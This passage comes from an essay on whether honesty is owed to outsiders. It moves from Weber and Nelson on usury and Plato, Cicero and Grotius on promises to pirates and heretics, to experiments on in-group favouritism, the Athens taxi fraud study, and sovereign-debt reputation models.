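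Weber's own chapter also gives a simpler explanation of why medieval Jews lent money. Towns would not admit them as citizens, they were outside the craft guilds, and the Church condemned lending at interest though people still needed loans. He mentions the Caursines, Christian merchants who dealt in money and paid princes for protection much as Jews did. If Christians in a similar legal position went into the same business, a special Jewish ethic explains little. The association of Jews with sharp finance also has its own history. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, Francesca Trivellato's *The Promise and Peril of Credit* (2019) examines how an antisemitic legend expressed widespread fears about the growth of private credit.

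### Nelson's universal otherhood

Nelson (1949), in *The Idea of Usury: From Tribal Brotherhood to Universal Otherhood*, followed the Deuteronomy verse through centuries of Christian argument. Medieval churchmen believed that all people were brothers, so they had trouble explaining why God had ever let anyone take interest from a foreigner. The Reformers, above all John Calvin, relaxed the ban on charging brothers interest. Calvin thought the ban had suited the circumstances of ancient Israel and that Christians could charge one another moderate interest. On Nelson's account, modern people came to treat everyone alike by applying to everyone the rule once reserved for outsiders.

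First Things' *Usury and Brotherhood* quotes the writer Lewis Hyde, who describes the law of Moses as a circle with gifts moving inside it and trade at the edge, and the usury debate as a long attempt to set the circle's radius. Christians made the radius infinite, and in these terms Nelson's moderns shrink it to zero, so that everyone is outside the circle.

A single rule for everyone helps outsiders only if it is the rule that protected insiders. When lenders start charging their brothers the same ten per cent they charge the Phoenician merchant, he still pays 110 and is no better off. If a group that kept faith only with its own members became impartial in the same way, its members would start cheating each other. Nelson's history is about insiders losing a favour, so it doesn't explain how strangers came to be owed honesty. Several of the codes above suggest that they were owed it long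 before Calvin.

Nelson's chronology is also open to doubt. The Caursines show that Christians were in the money trade during the Middle Ages, regardless of what theologians thought, and Weber places the first attempt to soften the Church's hostility to merchants in fifteenth-century Florence, several generations before Calvin. Nelson could answer that he was writing about doctrine, but then his evidence shows what religious authorities would permit, not whether ordinary people stopped making exceptions for their own group. Many people today would make an interest-free loan to a sister but not to a stranger. Experiments can show better than theology whether they are also more honest with a sister than with a stranger.

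### Robbers who keep faith with one another

Philosophers have debated the same boundary, mostly using promises rather than loans as the example. Someone who claims that a promise to a certain person does not bind might mean that the person is an outsider, that he doesn't keep promises himself, or that he has lost the right to complain because of his crimes. People often confuse these reasons. Changing one fact about a case at a time is a good way to find out which reason the claim depends on.

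In the first book of the *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Thrasymachus claims that injustice is stronger and more profitable than justice. Socrates gets him to agree that a city, an army or a band of thieves could not accomplish anything together if its members wronged one another. Socrates concludes that robbers who carry out a robbery together cannot be completely unjust, because some justice among them kept them from robbing each other as well as their victims.

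This seems right as an account of what groups need, but the victims would have been safer if the robbers had quarrelled among themselves. The robbers are just only to members of the band, so a traveller who has harmed nobody and always keeps his word gets no justice from them unless he joins.

Socrates wants the stronger conclusion that injustice weakens whoever has it. He argues that injustice has the same effect wherever it is found, so an unjust man will be divided against himself just as an unjust city is. The argument works only if robbing strangers and robbing comrades come from the same disposition. A robber who follows the rule "never rob a comrade, rob anyone else" need not be divided against himself. Thrasymachus could have made this reply, but by this stage he is assenting mainly to be agreeable.

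In his notes, Shorey cites later writers who judged the robbers less charitably. John Locke thought that thieves observe justice among themselves only as a rule of convenience, and Leslie Stephen called a thief's loyalty to his gang "a spurious or class morality". Socrates cares whether this loyalty is really justice, but the gang robs travellers in either case.

### Pirates and lawful enemies

In *De Officiis* (Latin and English text at Project Gutenberg), Cicero asks what a promise to an outsider requires. His main example is Regulus, a Roman general captured by the Carthaginians. They sent him to Rome to arrange an exchange of prisoners, after he swore to return if it failed. Regulus advised the senate against the exchange, then went back to be tortured. Cicero thinks he was right to return because justice and good faith obliged him to, not because the gods would be angry if he didn't.

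Regulus's captors were foreigners at war with Rome, so the obligation can't depend on the other side being Roman. It doesn't depend on their honesty either. Cicero discusses a line from a tragedy in which Atreus says he never gives his word to the faithless, and warns that anyone who adopts this as a principle may only be looking for a loophole for perjury.

Cicero makes an exception for pirates. If you promise them a ransom for your life and don't pay, he says, you have deceived no one, even if you swore an oath, because a pirate is not a lawful enemy but "the common foe of all the world".

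Cicero's argument rests partly on the pirate's wrongdoing, but the deciding factor seems to be whether an enemy belongs to the wider society of peoples who fight under common laws. His rule requires Romans to keep their oaths to a Carthaginian admiral who plunders the coast in a declared war, even if he does more harm than any pirate. It also lets them break an oath to a pirate who has always freed his captives as agreed. Belonging to this wider society is a form of membership, though a far more generous one than the robbers', and a pirate has excluded himself from it by his way of life.

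Elsewhere Cicero writes that there is one eternal law for all nations, not one law at Rome and another at Athens. It is hard to see how a pirate could fall outside such a law. He can deserve punishment for breaking it, but that does not explain why his captive may swear falsely to him. The exception also hurts captives. A pirate who has heard of it will not release anyone on a promise to pay later, so a captive whose money is at home loses his best chance of getting out.

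### Heretics and promises without authority

The next famous dispute concerned an outsider who had begun as an insider, the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus. Sigismund, king of the Romans, summoned him to the Council of Constance and promised him safe conduct, according to the church history that CCEL publishes online. Hus put up handbills in Prague announcing that he would go, and said he was willing to suffer the penalty for heresy if condemned. The council burned him in 1415.

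Protestants later cited the case as proof that Catholics kept no faith with heretics. The council defended itself on narrower grounds, decreeing that a prince's safe-conduct could not prevent a church court from trying a heretic, and that a prince who had done what he could to honour his promise owed nothing more. The historian Lisa Scott thinks it unlikely that Sigismund and his advisers failed to realise that the safe-conduct could not protect a heretic. She thinks it possible that they issued it in bad faith, but irrelevant to whether it was technically valid.

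The council's defence amounts to saying that Sigismund had promised something he had no power to give, which is not quite an argument from membership, reciprocity or wrongdoing. Rome had used the same device. Cicero reports that after the defeat at the Caudine Forks, two consuls made peace with the Samnites without the approval of the senate and people, and that the Romans handed the consuls over to the Samnites to annul the treaty. An outsider has good reason to fear this kind of excuse, because the promiser's own side decides afterwards how much authority the promiser had. Excluding Hus for his alleged wrongdoing had the same defect, since the council that judged his heresy also had an interest in silencing him.

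### Grotius on promises to anyone who can reason

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argues against Cicero's exception in *On Good Faith Between Enemies*, a chapter of his *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He begins with Augustine's view that people who become enemies still have a right to have promises to them kept. The obligation comes from reason and speech, and anyone who has these can be owed the keeping of a promise. Grotius allows that deceiving an enemy is sometimes lawful, but he thinks a promise is different because it gives the other person a new right. He adds that Pompey ended most of his conflict with the pirates by treaty, sparing their lives and giving them places to live if they gave up piracy.

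Grotius then builds a better argument for Cicero's side than Cicero had. It holds that anyone may punish an atrocious criminal, who can forfeit his life and property and so could also forfeit the right to have promises kept. Grotius answers that someone who makes an agreement with a criminal is no longer treating him as a criminal, and has in effect waived that penalty. Otherwise the agreement would be absurd, since one party would be making a promise while denying that the other could hold him to it. Because this reply depends on what the promiser knew, it works much better against a captive who knowingly bargains with a pirate than against someone who discovers the crimes afterwards.

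Another objection is that pirates extort promises by fear. Grotius accepts that this can release the person who was afraid. But a man who freely promises a ransom for his captured friend is bound, because nobody threatened him. An oath binds even a frightened captive, because he has sworn it to God, though his heirs need not pay. Promises made in a formally declared war bind even when they were made out of fear, because no war could end by agreement if the loser could disown the terms.

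Reciprocity has a limited place in this scheme. If one side breaks a clause of a treaty, the other is released from it unless they have agreed otherwise, and a party may withhold what it owes to offset a debt or an injury. But one side's general reputation for treachery does not release the other in advance. A peaceful stranger, a declared enemy and a pirate all start with the same claim to have promises kept, whether or not they belong to any group.

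Grotius admits that a promise to a pirate may be worth little in practice. Nations detest piracy so much, he writes, that they will not punish someone who breaks his word to a pirate. A man who promises a ransom for his friend still owes it once the friend is safely home, but nobody whose opinion he cares about will think worse of him if he keeps the money.

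## How people treat outsiders in experiments and markets

Grotius expected that nobody would think worse of a man who broke his word to a pirate. Experimenters have studied milder cases, in which the outsider comes from another country, city or clan. They have often tested whether people treat outsiders worse than insiders. They have much less often tested whether anyone else thinks worse of people who do this, though a passing stranger's safety depends mostly on that.

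### How much more people give to insiders

Most of the evidence comes from games of cooperation. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people each receive 10 units of money and decide how many to pass to the other. Each unit doubles in value when passed. If both pass everything, they end up with 20 each, and if both keep everything, they have 10 each. But each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does. The players are in much the same position as Hume's farmers, except that they act at the same time.

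The psychologists Balliet, Wu and De Dreu pooled 212 experiments in *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014) and found that people cooperate more with insiders than with outsiders, by 0.32 of a standard deviation. If contributions follow a bell curve, a random person playing with an insider gives more than a random person playing with an outsider about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if groups made no difference. The gap was only 0.19 of a standard deviation in games where one player gives and the other receives, and 0.42 in games where each player's earnings depend on what the other does.

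In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), Romano, Sutter and colleagues had 18,411 people play the game above twelve times, each time with a new partner. The partner was a compatriot, someone from another country, or a person of unknown nationality. Players gave more to compatriots, by 0.22 of a standard deviation on average. The gap ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela and was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations. Most players played for imaginary money, but in Brazil, India and Poland the researchers paid real money to about half the players, chosen at random. Favouritism did not differ between paid and unpaid players.

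In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, meeting an insider instead of an outsider multiplied the odds of a generous choice by 4.57. At that rate, someone who is generous to outsiders half the time would be generous to insiders 82 per cent of the time. How much people favoured compatriots varied far more within nations than between them, so a foreigner can infer little about how a partner will treat him from the partner's nationality. He may not be able to infer much from the partner's general kindness either, because players who were more generous overall also discriminated more, though this pattern reversed in some countries.

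Favouritism can also develop with experience. *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas* reports on people who played with ten partners from their own city and university and ten from another. The gap in how they treated the two groups developed over the course of the games, and overall it was about as large as in the pooled experiments.

Members of some groups show no overall favouritism towards each other. In *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, participants in a mentoring programme chose how to treat someone from their own centre and someone from another. Sixty-eight per cent made the same choice for both, 16 per cent cooperated more with the person from their own centre, and 16 per cent cooperated more with the person from the other. Perhaps a mentoring centre matters too little to people to count as a group in the way a nation or a religious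 minority does.

These games measure whether people do outsiders a favour, in the terms of the old codes on lending. A player who keeps his 10 units has not lied or broken a promise, and someone who withholds a favour may still keep honest accounts.

### What Athens taxi drivers charge a foreigner

Outright fraud is easier to observe in taxi rides. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) sent three men to an Athens taxi stand, a minute or two apart, to ride to the same place. One gave the destination in Greek and said nothing more. Another gave it in Greek and added that he did not know the city. The third said the same in English. Each carried a GPS logger that recorded the route, so the researchers could work out the detour and the correct fare. The men took 174 rides in all.

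| Passenger | Distance, compared with the shortest ride of the three | Rides with an inflated bill | Fare, compared with the lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek speaker who seems local | 1.03 | 5% | 1.04 |
| Greek speaker new to the city | 1.08 | 9% | 1.09 |
| English speaker new to the city | 1.08 | 19% | 1.19 |

Taxi drivers took longer detours with the foreigner and the visiting Greek, who both admitted that they did not know the way, but the foreigner's detours were no longer than the Greek's. Drivers inflated the foreigner's bill more often, mostly by inventing surcharges or charging the night tariff in daytime. Greece has one tariff for the whole country, so a Greek from anywhere is likely to know it. In the published version, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) estimate that not knowing the tariff makes a manipulated bill about fifteen percentage points more likely.

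The drivers seem to have cheated each passenger on whatever he could not check. It seems less likely that they spared the local because he could become a regular customer. In that case they should have treated the visiting Greek better than the foreigner in both respects, but the detours were the same. Athens also had about 14,000 taxis, so few passengers could expect to meet the same driver again.

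The experiment cannot completely separate being foreign from being ignorant, because no English speaker showed that he knew the tariff. The foreigner received an inflated bill on about 11 of his 58 rides and the visiting Greek on about 5, and with so few cases the difference could be chance. Still, the equal detours suggest that an outsider can partly protect himself by learning what a local knows, whatever the driver thinks of foreigners.

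### Whether favouritism is about reputation

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues thought that people help insiders because they expect help in return from someone in the group, though not necessarily from the person they helped. Psychologists call this bounded generalized reciprocity. On this view, people help insiders to protect their reputation within the group, the only place they think it matters, and not out of special affection.

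Yamagishi tested the idea by changing what the partner knows. When a player and her partner both know that they belong to the same group, she can expect him to favour her, and he can tell if she treats a fellow member badly. If she knows his group but he does not know hers, she no longer has reason to expect favours in return or to worry about her reputation, so she should favour him as before only if she simply likes insiders. The pooled experiments in *In-group favoritism in cooperation* support Yamagishi's prediction in part, since favouritism was stronger when both players knew.

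Experiments in which people are watched give less consistent results. In one of Yamagishi's later experiments, a painting that resembled eyes made people give more to insiders but not to outsiders, as one would expect if they cared only about their reputation among insiders. Romano and colleagues, with Yamagishi as a co-author, told players that half of their choices would appear online under a pseudonym and the rest would stay private. Players gave more to everyone when their choices were public, and they favoured compatriots equally in public and in private. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017), in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, also found that concern for reputation raised cooperation with both insiders and outsiders.

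This counts against the idea that people favour insiders only when someone is looking. It is weaker evidence against Yamagishi's broader view, because people who grew up where others would hear how they behaved may favour insiders out of habit, even when no one will find out. Players in the 42 nations did expect more from compatriots, and those who expected more also favoured them more. The public condition is mildly encouraging for outsiders, since people treated them better too when their choices were visible. But those choices were visible to anyone on the internet, and a trader mostly cares what her trading partners think.

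### Courts, churches and chances to meet strangers

Some theories of cultural evolution predict that favouritism is weaker where institutions make it safe to deal with strangers. Romano and colleagues tested this across their 42 nations and found that favouritism was no weaker where the rule of law was stronger or government more effective. It also had no clear relation to religiosity or church attendance.

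Overall giving did vary between nations, and was higher in those with egalitarian values and in those where it is easy to form new relationships. Individuals who saw more chances to get to know strangers also gave more to both insiders and outsiders. A large market offers many such chances, so trading with strangers might make people more generous to everyone without changing their preference for insiders.

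These correlations are weak evidence that meeting strangers makes people more generous. Generous people may seek out strangers or notice more opportunities to meet them, and a third condition, such as a nation's history of disease, could affect both. The researchers had planned to explain favouritism, and their later analysis of general cooperation was exploratory. They note that earlier studies in less industrialised societies found larger differences in favouritism between places, so the uniformity they observed may not hold outside modern nations.

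### Who punishes on an outsider's behalf

An experiment with two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, comes closest to measuring carry-over. Masuda (2012) compares its results with his own theory in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*. One player, the giver, received 10 kina and could pass any amount to a second player, who had nothing. A third player, the observer, had 5 kina and could spend 1 or 2 kina to punish the giver, who lost 3 kina for each one spent. Before learning how much the giver had passed, the observer chose a punishment for each possible amount.

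The players knew which clan the others came from but not who they were. The researchers varied whether all three players came from the same clan or only two did. Observers protected recipients from their own clan much more than recipients from the other clan, whichever clan the giver belonged to.

Observers punished givers less when only the recipient came from the other clan than when all three belonged to the same clan. Givers expected observers from their own clan to be lenient, and they broke the norm of sharing more often when such an observer was watching.

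So the observers cared about who had gone without as well as how much the giver had kept. This suggests that a stranger can't rely on a trader's own people to punish the trader. But the giver had made no promise, and people who tolerate stinginess toward outsiders might still object to fraud. Punishing also cost the observer money, whereas a merchant in Greif's coalition saves money by avoiding a known cheat, so he could shun someone for an offence that he would never pay to punish.

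### A model in which favouritism needs a double standard

Masuda's model shows how such leniency could keep favouritism going. The model has a large number of groups, and each round randomly pairs one person who can give help with one who needs it. Helping lowers the giver's payoff by *c* and raises the receiver's by *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. A share *r* of the meetings are between members of the same group. No two people meet twice, so givers can benefit from helping only through a good reputation.

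After each meeting, observers label people good or bad. Insiders keep a separate label for each member of their group. Outsiders do not know the members apart, so they give the whole group one label. The observers need three rules:

- how insiders judge a member's treatment of another member
- how insiders judge a member's treatment of an outsider
- how outsiders judge a group when one of its members has dealt with an outsider

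In a hypothetical example, helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 3, and half of all meetings are between insiders. Everyone helps insiders with a good label and nobody helps outsiders. Insiders mark down a fellow insider for refusing to help an insider with a good label, but not for refusing to help an outsider.

If a member refuses to help an insider, she keeps 1 but carries a bad label until her next turn to give. She can expect to need help about once before then, and half the time she will meet an insider who would otherwise have given her 3. The label therefore loses her 1.5 on average, so she does better to help. If she helps an outsider, she loses 1 and gains nothing, so she refuses. Favouritism is stable because *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, which holds with these numbers as long as more than a third of meetings are between insiders.

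Over one turn to give and one turn to receive, each person earns 1 on average. If they all helped outsiders as well, each would earn 2, but nobody gains by being the first to do so. The insiders' judgment would have to change. If insiders also marked a member down for refusing an outsider from a group in good standing, and outsiders marked down her group, then helping everyone would be stable under the same condition, *r* × *b* > *c*. In the terms used for the merchants, the carry-over is zero under the first rules, while under the second a member loses as much by refusing such an outsider as by refusing an insider.

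Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of behaviour and rules for judging it. In one version of his test, 270 of them produced full cooperation within groups and withstood both lone deviants and deviant groups. In 240 of these, people never helped outsiders. That does not make favouritism more likely in life, because the model leaves out how people come to adopt a rule. Total refusal to help outsiders was no longer stable when insiders had to judge a member by the same rule whether she was dealing with insiders or outsiders. When all three rules in the model had to be the same, only full cooperation remained.

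He concludes that urging people to treat outsiders better will achieve little unless their neighbours also start to judge them differently. The neighbours might do so, he suggests, because a member who refuses outsiders damages the whole group's reputation. The community of 200 traders had the same reason to stop one of its members from cheating strangers.

The observers in Papua New Guinea behaved partly as Masuda's model requires, since they took an offence by a clansman less seriously when the victim was an outsider. Masuda admits that the model does not account for the main finding, that observers protect victims who belong to their own clan. The model has so many groups that an observer from outside the giver's group almost never belongs to the victim's.

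### Favouritism without a double standard

Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, found favouritism even without a double standard. In their model, everyone judges insiders and outsiders by the same rule and helps anyone with a good reputation. But each group has its own record of everyone's reputation and does not share it with other groups. One observer in each group writes the record and occasionally makes a mistake.

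Suppose the rule is stern, so that helping a bad person is itself bad. The observer in group B mistakenly marks an honest member of group A as bad. Another member of A helps him, and A's observer approves because he is good in A's record. B's observer marks the helper as bad too, because the man he helped is bad in B's record. Anyone who then helps the helper may also be marked as bad. These mistakes accumulate until B's record of A's members is no more accurate than coin tosses. This does not happen within a group, because the giver and the observer consult the same record.

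When people get one label in a hundred wrong and half of all meetings are between insiders, they help insiders 99 per cent of the time and outsiders 50 per cent. Under a more lenient rule, which lets people help someone labelled bad and keep their own good label, outsiders get help about 97 per cent of the time.

The lenient rule is less stable, however. If help gives the recipient three times what the helper gives up, the lenient rule is stable only when more than two thirds of meetings are between insiders. Below that, someone who helps everybody without checking labels does better than those who check. With many groups, the stern rule needs only a third of meetings to be between insiders.

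An outsider in this model can suffer even though nobody thinks outsiders matter less. When a giver turns him away, her group doesn't object, because he has a bad reputation in their record. Telling them to treat outsiders equally would not help, since they already believe in equal treatment. He would gain more if the groups shared a single record, which leads to almost complete cooperation under both the stern and the lenient rule. A stranger with a good reputation in his own port had no obvious way to get it into the Maghribis' letters.

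## When cheating an outsider costs trust among insiders

The merchants in Greif's model avoid a known cheat because they expect one another to avoid him. They draw no conclusions about his character, though real people often do. An insider who sees a trader cheat a stranger may not care about the stranger but still wonder whether he will be cheated next. If he then takes his business elsewhere, the trader has lost insider trade by cheating an outsider, even though nobody meant to punish her.

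Economists worked out this idea while asking why governments repay foreign debts, since a foreign bank can do little if a government stops paying. The bank is an outsider, and the citizens who work for the government or invest under its laws are insiders. *Models of Sovereign Debt* (Cole and Kehoe 1997) distinguishes two kinds of reputation. With a partial reputation, a government's conduct affects only the relationship where it occurs, so a government that defaults loses only its lenders' trust. With a general reputation, its conduct affects every relationship, so the same default also makes workers, investors and allies trust it less.

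### Why the hope of borrowing again may not be enough

The usual explanation was that governments repay their debts because they want to be able to borrow again. But in 1989 the economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff pointed out that a government that defaults keeps the money it owed, and can save it abroad and use it in place of future loans.

Cole and Kehoe's model shows how this works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government plants a crop every second year. Planting costs 1, the harvest a year later is worth 1.5, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If the government borrows for each planting, it repays 1.1 after the harvest and keeps 0.4. If it instead defaults after a harvest, it can put 0.91 in a Swiss bank and spend the other 0.59. A year later the deposit has grown to 1, which pays for the next planting. By repeating this after each harvest, the government has 0.59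 to spend each time instead of 0.4 and never has to borrow again, so the threat to stop lending to it does not deter default.

The same thing happens with other numbers. At some point the value of a country's debt, measured in today's money, peaks, and from then on the country pays its lenders more than it gets from them. It would do better to default at that point and save the payments. Lenders can foresee this, so they lend nothing.

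Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lenders to small countries must rely on direct sanctions. Cole and Kehoe doubt this, because they see little evidence that anyone enforced debts that way in the twentieth century. Others question whether a defaulter can easily save. Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, cite the reply that banks in the lending countries may be unable to guarantee to return a defaulter's deposits. Cole and Kehoe accept that a defaulter can save safely, and look for something else it would lose by defaulting.

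### How a default can cost a government its workers

They suppose that a government is one of two types. A normal government breaks a contract whenever it gains by doing so. An honest government would suffer so much from breaking any contract that it never does. Nobody can tell the two apart as long as both pay, but if a government breaks a contract with anyone, everyone learns that it is not honest.

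In the model, everyone also knows when the relationship will end, and a normal government will cheat in the last year because it has nothing left to protect. Nobody will therefore work that year for a government known to be normal. This gives it no reason to pay its workers the year before, so nobody works for it then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year back to the present. A government that defaults on its lenders loses its workers too, so it gains nothing by paying the wages it owes. A normal government therefore either honours both contracts or breaks both.

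The effect depends on what the second relationship is worth. Suppose it is another loan, identical to the first, from bankers in another country. By defaulting on both, the government saves 2.2 instead of 1.1, and it loses two relationships that it could replace with its own savings. Lenders are no safer than before, even though each group hears about a default on the other and reacts.

Workers are harder to replace. Suppose a worker produces 1.5 a year for a wage of 1, so the government gains 0.5 from her every year. At 10 per cent interest, those future gains are worth 5 today. If the government broke both contracts, it would save the 1.1 it owes the bank and the 1 it owes the worker, but 2.1 is less than the 5 it would lose, so it pays them both. The worker can stand for anyone who has to commit effort or money before the government keeps its side of the bargain, such as an oil company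 drilling a well or a citizen opening a tortilla shop. But the benefits have to last. Cole and Kehoe think a joint project to build a single space station would not protect lenders, because the value of behaving well in it eventually runs out.

This calculation comes from a simpler version of the model, without a final year, which they published in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly Review*. They admit that workers in this version could just as well ignore a default, in which case nobody would lend. The honest type gives workers a reason to respond to a default.

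Even if honest governments are very rare, a normal government will keep paying for a long time to pass for an honest one. With the numbers above, a 1 per cent chance that a government is honest is enough to make a normal one pay its workers without fail until about eleven years before the relationship ends, whether it lasts twenty years or two hundred.

### Peru after 1985

Cole and Kehoe's example of a general reputation is Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, the country had a heavy foreign debt. He immediately limited payments on it to 10 per cent of exports. He also cancelled the contracts of the foreign oil companies, one of which he later nationalised. According to Cole and Kehoe, the press began to question his respect for property rights in general, and capital flight accelerated. They point out that keeping money from foreigners reduced his need to raise more, so investors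 who cared only about his finances should have felt safer. In their view, the investors moved their assets abroad because they no longer trusted him. In 1987 he planned to nationalise the banks and insurance companies.

If the money that left belonged to Peruvians, this is the kind of loss of trust among insiders that an outsider would hope for. But Cole and Kehoe give no figures and do not say how much of the money was Peruvian. García also moved against the lenders and the oil companies at almost the same time. A Peruvian factory owner might have ignored the default but been frightened when the government seized an oil company.

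### When some traders are honest only to insiders

In Cole and Kehoe's model, breaking one contract destroys all trust because the only honest type is honest toward everyone. Suppose instead that some traders would never cheat an insider but cheat outsiders whenever it is profitable. An insider who sees a trader cheat an outsider then knows that the trader may be an opportunist, who cheats anyone when it is profitable, or may cheat only outsiders.

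In a hypothetical group, 50 per cent of traders are honest to everyone, 30 per cent are honest only to insiders and 20 per cent are opportunists, but insiders cannot tell them apart. Trust in a trader is the probability that she will treat an insider honestly even when cheating would be profitable. It starts at 0.8, the combined share of the first two types. When a trader cheats an outsider, insiders learn that she belongs to the half of the group that is not honest to everyone. In that half, 30 out of every 50 traders are honest to insiders, so trust in her falls to 0.6. The table compares this group with two others.

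| Honest to everyone | Honest only to insiders | Opportunists | Trust before | Trust after she cheats an outsider | Share of trust lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.8 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.875 | 3% |

If insiders reduce their trade with her in proportion to their trust, the last column is the carry-over. It passes the one-half threshold from the original example only in the group without a double standard. In that group, even an opportunist would treat the stranger honestly, because cheating would gain her 2 but lose her insider trade worth 4. In the group where 70 per cent are honest only to insiders, she would lose insider trade worth about 0.11.

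The more common the double standard is, therefore, the less trust a trader loses among insiders by following it. When many traders cheat only outsiders, an insider who sees a trader cheat an outsider learns little about his own safety. He may well trust that trader almost as much as before, and he would be right to do so.

The double standard can leave outsiders unprotected even when it is not very common. If 20 per cent of traders are opportunists, the carry-over drops below one half once more than about 13 per cent are honest only to insiders. At that point, about two thirds of the traders would still never cheat anybody.

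A trader with a long record of honesty toward insiders loses less of their trust by cheating an outsider than a newcomer does, provided that insiders know some people are honest only to their own. Suppose that an opportunist has a one in ten chance of dealing with insiders for twenty years without cheating one of them. In the group that starts with 50 per cent honest to everyone, 30 per cent honest only to insiders and 20 per cent opportunists, insiders trust a trader with twenty clean years at 0.98. If she then cheats an outsider, their trust falls to 0.94, a loss of 4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a newcomer. If nobody in the group is honest only to insiders, one fraud against an outsider exposes her as an opportunist regardless of her record.

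Insiders may not reduce their trade in proportion to their loss of trust. An insider who gains 1 from an honest deal and loses 2 from a dishonest one should trade only if his trust in the trader is above two thirds. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the trader would lose all her insider business, which would deter her from cheating the outsider. An insider who stood to lose only 1 would still trade at 0.6. In the middle group of the table, cheating could therefore be deterred or not, depending on how much insiders stand to lose. Both kinds of insider would keep trading if trust fell from 0.9 to 0.875.

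Cole and Kehoe acknowledge that people might suspect a government of being some other type, and that some of these suspicions would produce no spillover between relationships. They nevertheless claim that lending survives as long as at least one type hates to break both kinds of contract. This can hold if workers take every default as proof that the government is normal. But if workers know that some governments cheat only foreigners, a normal government can default on its lenders, keep paying its workers and pass for one of those governments. If a 1 per cent chance that a government is honest can keep workers at their jobs for most of a long relationship, a 1 per cent chance that it is honest only toward workers might do the same. Even a rare double standard could therefore remove the lenders' protection in a long relationship.

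Observers in Papua New Guinea were more lenient toward people who gave little when the recipient was from the other clan, so double standards toward outsiders probably aren't rare.

### Why states have several reputations

In the version published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Cole and Kehoe suggest that the United States might keep a costly fishing treaty with Canada because breaking it could make the Japanese doubt a defence pact. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, give reasons to think the Japanese would not be worried.

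Downs and Jones disagree with the many scholars of international law who write as though a state had a single reputation that any broken treaty would damage. They argue that the same state often keeps some treaties much more reliably than others, and that other governments would be foolish to ignore this. They compare it to hiring a teenager to build a website and finding that he can't do it. If he has just moved to the neighbourhood, you may decide not to let him look after your house either. But if he has worked for you reliably for years, you conclude only that he overestimated his programming skills.

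Their explanation is that the cost of keeping an agreement varies, and a state breaks the agreement when the cost exceeds what the agreement is worth to it. Suppose a fishing treaty is worth 1 a year and an alliance is worth 4. In a year when keeping either costs 2, the state breaks the fishing treaty and keeps the alliance, so the breach gives its ally little reason to worry. If the cost rises to 5 and the state abandons its ally, the fishing partner should expect the state to break their treaty too. Downs and Jones conclude that a breach matters for another agreement only if the same kinds of trouble make both agreements costly to keep and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke.

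They point out that the United States fell behind on its United Nations dues while paying its NATO bills, and that officials in each organisation based their plans on their own organisation's experience with it. NATO members also fought together against Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia while quarrelling over banana sales.

The passing stranger does very badly on this view. He is worth nothing to the trader after today, so insiders who bring her business every month can reason that she would never cheat them, even if they think she has no scruples about cheating anyone. The insiders with most cause for concern are those whose business matters least to her. Downs and Jones similarly conclude that, among states, reputation does most to protect the strong, who need it least.

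Their evidence is mostly examples chosen to illustrate the argument. They say the literature contains almost no cases of one breach ruining a state's reputation in every other area, but a smaller spillover would be easy to miss. They also make an exception for new governments, which have not had time to build separate reputations. García had only just taken office when he limited Peru's debt payments, so the reaction that Cole and Kehoe describe may not generalize to governments with longer records.

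Downs and Jones also distinguish losing trust in a state from trying to coerce it. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record, but it was trying to change China's behaviour and did not expect China to cheat on trade. A government that has lost trust in another cuts back where it could be hurt most, whereas one that wants to coerce another cuts back where the other will suffer most.

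### What defaults have cost governments

Evidence about debt can show whether people draw conclusions about character at all. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Tomz studied three centuries of lending to governments. In his theory, investors don't know what kind of borrower a government is, and they revise their beliefs about it when it acts unexpectedly. According to Tomz and Wright, he found no evidence that creditors explicitly used trade sanctions to punish defaulters, and little evidence that they used or even threatened force to collect debts. Other researchers disagree with him about force in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. If Tomz is right, fear of punishment explains less of the repayment, so concern for reputation probably explains more.

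Ozler (1992), in *Have Commercial Banks Ignored History?*, found that countries that had defaulted in the 1930s or after the war got worse terms on later bank loans, though earlier defaults made no clear difference. Newly independent countries paid rates as high as the old defaulters, so lenders apparently treated a government with no record much like one with a bad record.

Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) examined 54,881 loans and bonds that private foreign creditors had provided to 120 emerging and developing economies since 1970. Governments in default could almost always still borrow, but from fewer lenders and in smaller amounts. The volume of new credit fell by more than half and stayed down for over a decade. Some of the fall may reflect the economic trouble that led to the default. Still, it suggests that a bad reputation with lenders is expensive, which is some evidence against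 Bulow and Rogoff's argument. The study does not show that anyone other than lenders lost trust.

Tomz and Wright looked for a spillover between two kinds of breach, defaulting on loans and seizing foreign-owned businesses. If either would ruin a government's reputation with all investors, it might as well do both at once and gain more for the same loss. In their simulations of such a general reputation, governments almost always did both together. But in the data they collected for 1929 to 2004, the two came in alternating waves, with defaults most common in the 1930s and 1980s and seizures in the 1970s. This seems to count against a general reputation. However, foreigners had more money in businesses in the 1970s and more in loans in the 1980s, so governments may have taken whatever there was most of.

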